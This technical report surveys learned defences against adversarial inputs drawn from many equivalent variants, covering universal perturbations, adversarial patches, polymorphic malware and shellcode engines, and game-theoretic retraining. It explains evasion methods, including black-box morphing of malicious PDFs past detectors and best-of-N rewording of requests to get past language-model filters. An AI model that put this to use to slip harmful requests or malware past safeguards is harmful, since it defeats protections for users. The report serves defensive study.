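# Learned defences against adversarial examples drawn from many equivalent variants

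## Adversarial inputs, learned defences and sets of equivalent variants

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The standard example is a photograph with a faint pattern added, in which a person still recognises the object but an image classifier (a model that assigns each image one label from a fixed list) gives it the wrong label. Other examples are a malicious program rearranged until a virus scanner passes it and a request reworded until the filter in front of a language model lets it through.

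Many defences against such inputs are machine-learning models. Engineers collect examples of attacks and fit a model that recognises, or strips out, what the examples have in common. This works against an attacker who keeps using the same pattern, but it may not work against one who draws each attack from a large set of variants that look different and do the same harm, as some computer virus writers have done since 1990. This report calls that set a pool, and the procedure that produces its members a generator.

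### Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and patches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a deep network misclassify images by adding changes that people hardly notice. They found each change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that most of the effect comes from many small changes adding up. A neuron multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and sums the products. An attacker who may shift each value by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ by moving each value the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This increase can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, because a colour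 image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

The limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is the largest distance, in a stated metric, that an adversarial example may lie from the original input. Two metrics recur in this literature: the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Some adversarial examples have no original to stay close to. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and criticises defence papers for assuming restrictions that real attackers rarely face. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits it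 to "a modified testing sample". The wider meaning fits malware and text better, since attackers there can often submit anything that achieves their goal. It also allows many more variants than a limit on how much an attacker can change a given photograph.

The attacks of 2013 needed a fresh search for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker can compute one small change in advance and add it to almost anything. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, give the condition in a convenient form. Write $C$ for the classifier, $\mu$ for the distribution of natural images and $v$ for the change. Then $v$ is a universal perturbation if

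$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x+v)\neq C(x)\big)\;\ge\;\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v\|_p\le\xi .$$

The label changes on at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, and the perturbation's size stays within the budget $\xi$. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write this minimum share as $1-\delta$ instead.) Akhtar and colleagues require $\delta\ge 0.8$ and set $\xi=10$ for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, about 4% of the average norm of their images. Researchers call the probability on the left the fooling ratio. It counts every changed label, even when the change corrects a mistake by the classifier. With the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.7% across six networks on 50,000 validation images.

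Their algorithm starts from $v=0$ and goes through a set of sample images. For each image $x$, if the classifier still gives $x+v$ the original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves $x+v$ across the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ back into the budget if necessary. It repeats this pass until the fooling ratio on the sample is high enough. Reshuffling the images yields a different $v$ that also works, so the algorithm is a generator in the sense above.

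An adversarial patch gives up on being faint and confines the change to one region of the picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replace part of an image with a printed-sticker design $p$, which they optimise over random images $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log\Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

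Here $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image and $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. Averaging over scenes makes the patch work in scenes it was not designed for. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed beside the banana as a sticker, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

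### Detectors, removers and retrained models

A learned defence can flag an attack, undo it, or make the model give the right answer despite it. Each approach involves training a model on different data.

A detector classifies an input as harmless or adversarial. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) first train an ordinary classifier. They then use a single attack method to make one adversarial example from every training image, and label the original images 0 (harmless) and the adversarial ones 1. With the classifier's weights frozen, they train a small network on this combined set to read the classifier's internal activations and output the probability that the input is adversarial. Their detectors also caught similar and weaker attacks. Any detector can flag harmless inputs too, and the share it flags is its false positive rate. Vassilev and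 colleagues caution that, according to recent theory, detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as building a classifier that resists them, even though it looks easier.

Some detectors use no attack examples. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one that models how a network's hidden neurons respond to natural images, without knowledge of the attacker. Because such a detector is not trained on attack variants, it cannot overfit to them.

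A remover transforms the input before the classifier receives it. Akhtar and colleagues call theirs a rectifier, and they want a function $R$ for which

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(R(x+v))=C(x)\big)\approx 1 .$$

They attach the remover $R$ to the front of a frozen classifier and train $R$ on clean and perturbed images, using the label that the classifier gives the clean image as the target. $R$ therefore does not need to recover the original pixels, and it is not trained to correct mistakes that the classifier already makes on clean images.

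Retraining changes the classifier instead. Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data, with correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\xi} L(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the change $r$ within the budget that raises the loss $L$ most, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower that worst loss. In practice, the trainer keeps generating new attacks against the current model. This takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A faster version computes some perturbations once and reuses them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, expect a model trained that way to resist only those fixed perturbations.

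### Code that changes itself

The expressions 3+1 and 6−2 both give 4, but a processor executes different instructions to evaluate them. Virus authors likewise vary a program's instructions without changing what it does. Many encrypt the main body of the virus under a key that changes with every copy, so a scanner can match only the decryptor, the short routine that unlocks the body. Oligomorphic code picks each piece of the decryptor from a small set of alternatives. Memorial, a Windows 95 virus, could produce 96 decryptor patterns, few enough to list. Polymorphic code carries a mutation engine that writes a new decryptor for each copy, but the decrypted body in memory can stay the same. Metamorphic code has no constant body because it rewrites the whole program, including the mutation engine, by changing registers, reordering independent instructions or inserting instructions that do nothing.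 How much variety real engines produce has to be measured.

### Equivalence

Two variants are equivalent if both achieve the attacker's goal, however different they look. Equivalence therefore depends on the goal. For example, one sticker may cause a classifier to label a banana "toaster", and another may cause it to label the banana "teapot". The two stickers are equivalent if the attacker wants any wrong label, but not if the attacker wants "toaster".

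In malware, equivalence can be exact, with two files running differently but producing the same program behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues list the need to preserve malware's intended function among the constraints on attackers. Exact equivalence helps the attacker because swapping two independent instructions never breaks a program, so a generator can apply such swaps without checking the results. Twenty independent places with two options each give about a million working files.

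Image attacks mostly offer approximate equivalence, meaning similar success rates. Brown and colleagues trained a patch to resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much but not all of its power to fool the classifier. Two universal perturbations with fooling ratios of 80% must both succeed on at least 60% of images, but they may fail on different ones. "Similar" also needs a fixed threshold. If it meant "within five points", 80% would match 84% and 84% would match 88%, but 80% would not match 88%. Requiring every member of the pool to reach the same $\delta$ avoids this problem. The generator usually has to search for each new perturbation or test it, because no simple rewriting rule guarantees that the result still works.

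### What a defence can learn from a pool

A defender has only a sample of the pool of variants. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure which ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. (A procedure that reacts to the model has no fixed distribution.) It then matters whether the defence learns an invariant, a property that every variant in the pool shares and that a defence could test for, or learns only the variants in its training set.

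Suppose that a program fails on each of these ten strings:

`tarokle, gurokib, rokvane, bisarok, merokud, forokyp, rokzelu, wadirok, cerokin, hurokts`

The defender trains on the first five. Several rules fit them perfectly, and the training score cannot tell these rules apart.

| Rule | Caught among the five training strings | Caught among the other five | Caught among all ten after the attacker deletes "rok" |
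|---|---|---|---|
| The string is on the list of five | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The string contains an *a* or a *u* | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The string contains "rok" | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The vowel rule fits the sample by coincidence. It detects attacks fairly well but also flags "cat" and "sun", so a defender who tested it on enough harmless strings would discard it. The "rok" rule is the invariant, and it catches every string in the pool.

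If "rok" is deleted, the strings become `tale, guib, vane, bisa, meud, foyp, zelu, wadi, cein, huts`, and no letter occurs in all ten. If "rok" caused the program to fail, the shortened strings are harmless and the defence has succeeded. If "rok" was only an artefact of the generator, the shortened strings do the same harm and the best of the three rules catches none of them. Retraining on five of them cannot reveal a substring common to all ten. Even a plain list of known attacks now produces false positives, because "tale", "vane", "wadi" and "huts" are ordinary words. An invariant therefore gives lasting protection only if the harm depends on it.

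Every variant in the pool still causes harm, however it has been rewritten. A defender who can safely run a suspect input can test for that harm directly. Virus scanners do this by letting a file decrypt itself in an isolated environment and then examining the decrypted body. This test does not work for an image classifier, because checking whether an image causes an error requires the correct label, which the classifier is supposed to provide.

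Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) describe a real counterpart to the toy pool in *Polygraph*, a system that writes signatures for polymorphic worms, which spread over a network and re-encode themselves at each infection. They divide an attack into invariant bytes, which must stay the same for it to work, wildcard bytes, which can take any value, and code bytes, which a mutation engine produces. One attack on the Apache web server must contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and a value that overwrites a return address. Each of these strings is too short or too common to serve as a signature alone, so Polygraph looks for several together. Newsome and colleagues surveyed more than fifteen vulnerabilities and found that nearly all required some invariant content, because a worm must send a vulnerable server the expected input. This constraint doesn't apply to a virus stored in a local file, so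 its generator can disguise every byte.

They also found the other sort of invariant in the output of Clet, a polymorphic engine. Some strings appeared in all 100 outputs they generated, though they judged that a better engine could reduce the number of such strings. Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna (2007) showed in *Catch Me, If You Can* that worms aimed at web applications can lack the useful sort of fixed bytes, on which such signatures rely.

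No protocol dictates what must stay fixed in a universal perturbation, and the evidence for an invariant is harder to interpret. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for one network by reshuffling the sample images. The perturbations showed visually similar patterns, but the normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for perpendicular ones, did not exceed 0.1. Metzen and colleagues took the same work to mean that many universal perturbations have little in common. Both readings are tenable because the inner product compares patterns pixel by pixel, so a fine texture shifted sideways by a few pixels can score near zero against the original. An upper limit of 0.1 is also not negligible, since two random patterns of 150,528 values would typically score about 0.003. The perturbations are therefore not near copies, but they may share a texture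 that a network could learn to recognise.

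## Models of an attacker who draws from a pool

A network that has learned to recognise a shared texture stops attacks only while the attacker keeps sending perturbations with that texture. How long that lasts depends on the attacker's resources. The table lists four attackers in order of strength, and each can also do everything the weaker ones can.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the defender can know |
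|---|---|---|
| Replaying | A fixed, finite pool of variants | In time, every variant |
| Sampling | A generator that takes no account of the defence | The distribution of variants, from captured samples or from a copy of the generator |
| Selecting | A generator, and a pass-or-fail answer for each variant tried | What the generator produces, but not which variants the attacker keeps |
| Optimising | Enough access to the defence to search for variants that defeat it | Only the limits on the attacker, such as a perturbation budget |

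The Memorial virus, which has 96 decryptor patterns, is an example of a replaying attacker. If every pattern is equally likely, a defender needs to capture about 494 copies on average to see all 96, and a plain list of the patterns is then a complete defence. For a pool of a million variants, the average rises to about 14 million copies. A defender facing a sampling attacker therefore has to rely on what the captured variants have in common with the rest.

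Even a large sample of a generator's output can mislead the defender when the attacker selects which variants to send. If a detector stops 98% of the output, the attacker sends only variants from the remaining 2%, so the detector stops none of them.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, built such an attacker for malicious PDF files. It uses a program that randomly inserts, deletes or replaces an object in the file, a sandbox that checks whether the file is still malicious, and the detector, which returns only "accept" or "reject". The simple version applies random edits until the file is no longer malicious, then submits the last malicious version to the detector. If the detector rejects it, the attacker starts again from the original file. All 500 test files eventually evaded both learned detectors tested, after an average of about 1,050 attempts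 against PDFRATE and about 1,550 against Hidost.

A guided version needs far fewer attempts. For each random sequence of edits, it records the number of edits $m$ after which the malware stops working and the number $r$ after which the detector accepts the file. The attack succeeds when $r<m$. Otherwise it keeps the 5 sequences out of 20 with the largest $m-r$ and continues from a point along each. Against PDFRATE this usually took three to six rounds of 20 sequences. The detector still returns only pass or fail, but the method is already close to optimisation.

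Dang and colleagues also made Hidost's threshold stricter and allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file. The guided attack then succeeded on 62% of files and the random one on 8%. They suggest that a detector could record past queries, because the files an attacker submits during a search tend to resemble one another.

An optimising attacker searches for a variant that gets through instead of relying on random draws. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can guide this search by calculating how each change to the input affects the network's output. The attacker can also retrain the generator until most of the variants it produces get through.

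### The contest as a min-max problem

Let $\theta$ be the defence's parameters and $L(\theta,v)$ its average loss when the attacker uses variant $v$. For a detector, $L$ can simply be the probability that the attack passes. The attacker chooses a distribution $q$ over variants from a set $Q$ of possible distributions, and the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[L(\theta,v)\big].$$

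The attackers differ in $Q$, the set of distributions they can choose from. For a replaying or sampling attacker, $Q$ contains one fixed distribution, so there is nothing to maximise over and the defender has an ordinary training problem. A selecting attacker can drop variants from the generator's output but cannot add any. An optimising attacker can choose any distribution over the inputs that the constraints allow.

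It may seem that an attacker would always want to spread $q$ over many variants. In this formula, however, the attacker chooses after seeing $\theta$, and an average can never exceed its largest term. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that the best $q$ therefore collapses onto a single worst variant. They wanted to train against varied attacks, so they added a reward for spread, $\lambda H(q)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution. If nothing else restricts $q$, the best choice becomes

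$$q(v)\;\propto\;\exp\big(L(\theta,v)/\lambda\big),$$

which favours the most harmful variants but gives the others some weight. In their experiments, which fit a separate distribution around each image, the average distance between two sampled perturbations was 1.95 in the $\ell_2$ norm. It was 1.56 for a standard attack restarted from random points, and the two were about equally harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets up the attacker's problem differently and also arrives at a best distribution that gives no single perturbation positive probability.

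Variety itself helps the attacker when the defender can respond to past attacks, or when neither side knows the other's next move. Suppose a pool has $M$ variants and a defence can block any $k$ of them. The attacker always gets through if they know which $k$ are blocked, and never does if the defender knows which variant comes next. If neither knows, an attacker who draws uniformly gets through with probability $1-k/M$, whichever $k$ the defender blocks. The defender can limit any attacker to the same probability by blocking $k$ variants at random. With a million variants and 10,000 blocked, 99% of attacks get through. If all $M$ variants share an invariant that the defence can test for, one test blocks them all.

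Randomising also matters in the much larger game formed by real classifiers and perturbations. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that without it, an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change, may not exist. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that when both sides may randomise, approximate equilibria always exist and it no longer matters who commits first. A defender who publishes a single fixed model gives up this benefit. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, assume that the defender moves first because a classifier's parameters are often public.

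### Cycling and fictitious play

Retraining on each new attack is the natural response, but it never ends in the game with two variants and one block. When the defender blocks A, the attacker switches to B. When the defender blocks B instead, A works again.

Hamm and Mehra measured the same thing in a classifier of handwritten digits. They attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes every pixel's value by a fixed amount in the most harmful direction. They retrained the classifier on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, attacked the new classifier, and repeated this for 80 rounds. The table shows error rates when each pixel's value could change by a tenth of its range.

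| Classifier | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 93.3% | 21.5% | 93.3% |
| Retrained on attack 1 | 1.1% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Retrained on attack 2 | 90.4% | 1.0% | 84.0% |
| After 80 rounds | 8.7% | 5.3% | 13.1% |

Retraining on the second attack almost completely undid the protection against the first. Eighty rounds greatly reduced the problem at this budget, but not at twice the budget. At the larger budget, the final classifier had an error rate of 3.1% under a new attack and 68.8% under the attack from round 1, so a defender who tested only against the latest attack would have thought it safe.

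Fictitious play is a method from game theory in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far instead of to the last move. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, applied it to classifiers. Write $D_0$ for the clean training images, $D_i$ for the same images with the universal perturbation $\xi_i$ added, and $f_i$ for the classifier from round $i$. In round $n$ the two players choose

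$$\xi_n=\arg\max_{\xi}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f_i,D_\xi),\qquad f_n=\arg\min_f\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f,D_i).$$

The attacker looks for a perturbation that works against the average past classifier, and the defender trains on all past perturbations equally. At the end, the defender answers each input with a classifier drawn at random from the series. In the two-variant game, the cycle then no longer matters, because the share of classifiers that block each variant approaches half.

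Storing every past classifier takes a lot of memory, but a universal perturbation takes only as much as one image. Pérolat and colleagues therefore keep all the past perturbations and train a single classifier on them, which the attacker targets. They give older data more weight so that this classifier imitates the average of the past classifiers. In round 3, the clean images count for 71% of the training loss, the first perturbation for 21% and the second for only 8%. This weighting protects against forgetting, but it gives a new attack little influence at first.

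Fictitious play has no general guarantee of convergence in this setting. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018), which uses it to protect control systems from false sensor readings, notes that the convergence result covers zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. That result does not cover neural networks with continuous parameters. Even a long history of attacks is only a sample of the pool, so the classifier still has to learn an invariant to resist the rest.

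### Generators that learn a distribution of universal perturbations

A trained generator can produce a new universal perturbation almost instantly, whereas the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has to run again for each one. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) train a generator to make an unchanged target classifier mislabel images. They feed the generator 100 random numbers, scale the perturbation it outputs to fit the budget, and add it to training images. After training, each new set of random numbers gives a new perturbation.

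A generator might ignore its random input and always produce the same pattern. To check for this, Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of outputs during training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The mean squared difference between the outputs kept growing, and the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, never rose above 0.8. The outputs therefore differed, but Hayes and Danezis describe their structural similarity as high, which again suggests a shared texture.

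Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, reward variety directly. Their generator turns 10 random numbers into a perturbation and has two training objectives. If $q'_c$ is the probability that the target classifier still gives a perturbed image its original label $c$, the fooling loss is

$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c).$$

The diversity loss $L_d$ is lower when the classifier's outputs for two differently perturbed versions of the same image differ more. The generator is trained to minimise $L_f+\lambda L_d$. Across seven target networks, the average fooling ratio of 100 generated perturbations ranged from 77.6% to 96.4%, with a standard deviation below 3 points for each network. This small variation within each network is consistent with a pool of approximately equivalent variants.

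Mopuri and colleagues measure diversity by adding the perturbations to 50,000 test images and counting how many labels make up 95% of the classifier's predictions. For one network the count was 257, compared with 173 for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. More diversity reduced the fooling ratio, as these results for another network show:

| Weight $\lambda$ on diversity | Fooling ratio | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
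|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Hayes and Danezis found that generators with varying random input did about as well as generators trained to produce one fixed perturbation. On one network, the error rates were 66.6% and 66.1% respectively. This is probably because their training has no term that rewards diversity, so the generator varies its output only where doing so doesn't weaken the attack.

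The number of labels a pool produces is a poor guide to how hard the pool is to defend against. A single perturbation could scatter images over 300 labels, even though a detector would need only one example to recognise it. Two patterns with nothing in common could also push images towards the same few labels. The defender needs to know how many examples a detector needs before it can recognise the rest of the pool, and neither diversity measure gives that number.

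An attacker with a generator can also optimise by retraining it against each new defence. Hayes and Danezis retrained the generator and the classifier in turn for 20 rounds. Each time the classifier was retrained, it correctly labelled nearly all the images from the current generator. The next generator still succeeded, and by the last round the attack's success had fallen by only 25%.

### Repeated draws

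An attacker with many variants can try many times. If each variant passes a defence independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ passes is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.02$ and $N=50$, this is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs 149 variants. Reducing $p$ to 0.002 multiplies that number by about ten, so a better detector forces the attacker to try more variants but does not stop the attack while variants are easy to draw.

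The calculation is correct for fresh draws from one generator against one fixed detector that passes 2% of them. It fails when the 2% is an average over different situations. For example, a detector might have a 98% chance of having learned an invariant present in every variant, and a 2% chance of having learned nothing useful. Any one variant would then pass with probability 0.02, but all 50 would pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes would also be 2%. At the other extreme, an attacker who tries every variant in a pool of 50, exactly one of which passes, is certain to succeed.

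Results for language models lie between these extremes, because some harmful requests are much easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that attempts at one request are independent but that $p$ differs between requests and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests for which all $N$ attempts fail is then

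$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Taking $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=4.9$ keeps the average pass rate at 2%, but at least one of 50 attempts now succeeds for only 22% of requests. Even 1,000 attempts succeed for only 42%, whereas a uniform 2% would make success practically certain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern: failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts on any one problem, but much more slowly on average, because a few very hard problems dominate what remains.

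Success on one attempt is a poor predictor of success on many. Feng and colleagues tested simple random changes to the text of a request against a rival method, ADV-LLM, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The random changes did worse on a single attempt but overtook ADV-LLM at 15 attempts. The beta model used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average.

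An attacker who finds a variant that passes may not need to draw again. Suppose that 10,000 computers run the same detector with a 2% pass rate. A sampling attacker who sends each computer a fresh variant reaches about 200 of them. A selecting attacker who owns a copy of the detector needs about 50 private trials on average to find a variant that passes, and can then send it to all 10,000. But an attacker who reuses a single variant is now a replaying attacker with a pool of one, so the defender can stop the attack by adding one entry to a blocklist. The attacker gains more from reuse the longer the defender takes to capture the variant and update every copy of the detector.

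Reuse also works less well against a system whose responses to the same input vary randomly. A language model may comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^k$. A prompt that works nine times out of ten has about a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

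### Test conditions

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Removers and retrained classifiers do not flag inputs, so the comparable measure for them is how much accuracy they lose on clean inputs.

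Three test conditions distinguish the attackers. One uses unseen variants, which come from a generator used in training but do not appear in the training data. This measures protection against a sampling attacker, provided that the tester also removes near-copies of training attacks. Otherwise, a defence that has only memorised its training set can do well.

A test on an unseen generator uses variants from a procedure that the defender did not use in training. This second test can reveal that a defence passed the first test by learning an artefact of one generator, like the "rok" in the toy example.

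In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Selecting and optimising attackers are both adaptive, so the tester needs to state how much access the attacker had and how many queries it made. The theoretical limit on detection that Vassilev and colleagues describe also concerns adaptive attacks.

One experiment can combine several conditions. Pérolat and colleagues tested each classifier on a universal perturbation that was computed against that classifier and had not been used in training, so the attack was adaptive and the variant unseen, but the generator was the one used in training. Hamm and Mehra changed the generator as well. They used a min-max method to train a classifier against one-step attacks. At the budget in the table above, its error rate under such attacks was at most 8.5%, including under one computed specifically against it. They then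 trained a small neural network to attack the same classifier within the same budget, and the error rate rose to 95.6%. The change of generator accounts for most of this difference, since the error rate had stayed low under an adaptive attack from the generator used in training.

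## Polymorphic machine code: measured variety and field observations

A mutation engine for machine code outputs strings of bytes, so researchers can measure the variety of its pool directly. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2010) did this for six engines in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*. Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw, such as a missing check on the length of an input. In polymorphic shellcode, they studied only the decryptor, or decoder, because an attacker can encrypt the payload but not the code that has to run first. The decoder is typically 30 to 50 bytes long.

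### Scoring six mutation engines

They ran one piece of shellcode through each engine 10,000 times and extracted the decoders. They treated a decoder of $d$ bytes as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 255, which is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Their first measure, variation strength, is the average spread of an engine's points:

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{T},\qquad V=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_j}.$$

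Here $N$ is the number of decoders, $\mu$ is the average decoder and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each byte, and the other entries show which bytes vary together. Each $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ is the standard deviation of the cloud of points along one of its axes. For independent, uniformly random bytes, $V$ should be close to 73.9, the standard deviation of a single such byte, and Song and colleagues measured 73.74.

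Variation strength overrates some trivial changes. If an engine puts a varying amount of padding in front of a constant decoder, every later byte moves and the variance rises. The second measure, propagation strength, therefore compares decoders in pairs, after rotating one of them to the position where the two match best:

$$\delta(x,y)=\min_{r}\frac{\|x-\mathrm{rot}(y,r)\|}{\|x\|+\|y\|},\qquad R=\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{d}\Big)\cdot\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\delta(x_i,x_j).$$

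The function $\mathrm{rot}(y,r)$ shifts the bytes of $y$ left by $r$ places, and bytes that drop off the front rejoin at the end. Here $\eta$ is the number of bytes that stay constant across the engine's output, so an engine that leaves a fixed string loses part of its score. The final score is the product $VR$ divided by its value for uniformly random bytes.

| Source of the byte strings | Variation strength | Propagation strength | Score |
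|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, 0 to 255 | 73.74 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| ADMmutate | 68.76 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| CLET | 53.00 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 53.24 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random bytes, 0 to 127 | 36.90 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Jcadd | 44.62 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Fnstenv | 15.70 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| C4d | 14.62 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In the first version of the study, published in 2007 under the same title, Song and colleagues gave slightly lower scores, such as 0.91 for ADMmutate and 0.63 for CLET, but ranked the engines in the same order.

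CLET has the second-highest score of the six engines, yet every decoder it produced contained the same 9-byte string, so a defender could recognise all 10,000 samples by searching for it. The string lowers the score only in proportion to its length, which is a 22.5% reduction for a 40-byte decoder. Its instructions clear the processor's registers and set up the decoding loop. CLET's documentation acknowledges this weakness, and Song and colleagues expected later versions to remove the string. It is therefore an artefact of the generator, like "rok" in the toy example.

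The score measures scatter, not difficulty of detection. The random strings limited to values from 0 to 127 score higher than Jcadd, although a defender can recognise them all by checking that every byte is below 128. A generator that chose only 0 or 255 for each byte, with equal probability, would have a variation strength of 127.5 and score well above 1. Song and colleagues call their metric an approximation at best, because distances between byte values do not reflect how instructions work. They chose it because a widely scattered pool is more likely to overlap with harmless traffic.

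### The claim that the class is intractable

Song and colleagues conclude that modelling polymorphic shellcode with signatures, or with certain kinds of statistical model, is likely intractable. They base this on the six engines and on a computer search for other code that behaves like a decoder.

To compare the engines, Song and colleagues drew each decoder as a row of grey pixels and stacked the rows, so a constant byte appears as a vertical stripe. C4d and Fnstenv left wide stripes, Shikata Ga Nai's decoders fell into roughly three groups, and ADMmutate left only a 4-byte stripe, which they considered too short for a signature. No stripe was common to all six engines. A detector that learns one engine's stripe should therefore fail on another engine, though only a test on an unseen generator could confirm this.

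The search looked for 10-byte strings that modify nearby memory when run as code. It started from about 45,000 known decoder strings and repeatedly altered and recombined the most promising ones. After several weeks it had found about two million different strings. Their bytes were spread almost evenly over the possible values, and a plot of all their three-byte sequences looked full. Song and colleagues took this to mean that self-modifying code fills the space of possible strings.

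The data do not fully support that conclusion. There are $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) strings of 10 bytes, so two million is a tiny sample, and the search did not draw it at random. Two million such strings contain at most 16 million three-byte sequences, fewer than the 16.8 million possible, so even a plot that looks full must have gaps. Some of the spread probably comes from bytes that do not affect the behaviour, because the search could change those freely.

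A simple test could identify a set of variants even if their bytes were spread perfectly evenly. For example, there are $256^9$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) 10-byte strings whose values add up to a multiple of 256. Across this set, each byte is uniformly distributed and any nine of the ten are independent, so a plot of three-byte sequences would show only noise. But adding up the bytes is enough to tell whether a string belongs to the set, and only one random string in 256 passes this test.

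Song and colleagues used their own test for self-modifying code to score each string in their search. It ran the string in a monitored environment and recorded which memory the code read and changed. The claim of intractability is therefore about models of byte patterns, and it rests on measurements rather than a proof. It still matters for learned defences, since many of them learn only byte patterns. Song and colleagues recommend modelling normal traffic instead. They also note that a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean hundreds of alerts per second on a fast network.

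### A vast pool with a simple test

Another part of some shellcode shows how little the size of a pool can matter. An attacker often knows only roughly where in memory the injected code will land, and so puts a run of harmless instructions in front of it. Execution can begin anywhere in this filler and slide forward to the decoder. The documentation of ADMmutate lists 55 one-byte instructions that can serve as filler. If each byte can be any of the 55, a 100-byte filler has

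$$55^{100}\approx10^{174}$$

forms. No defender could list them, but a defender can check whether all 100 bytes are among the 55. The probability that 100 uniformly random bytes pass this check is

$$\Big(\frac{55}{256}\Big)^{100}\approx10^{-67}.$$

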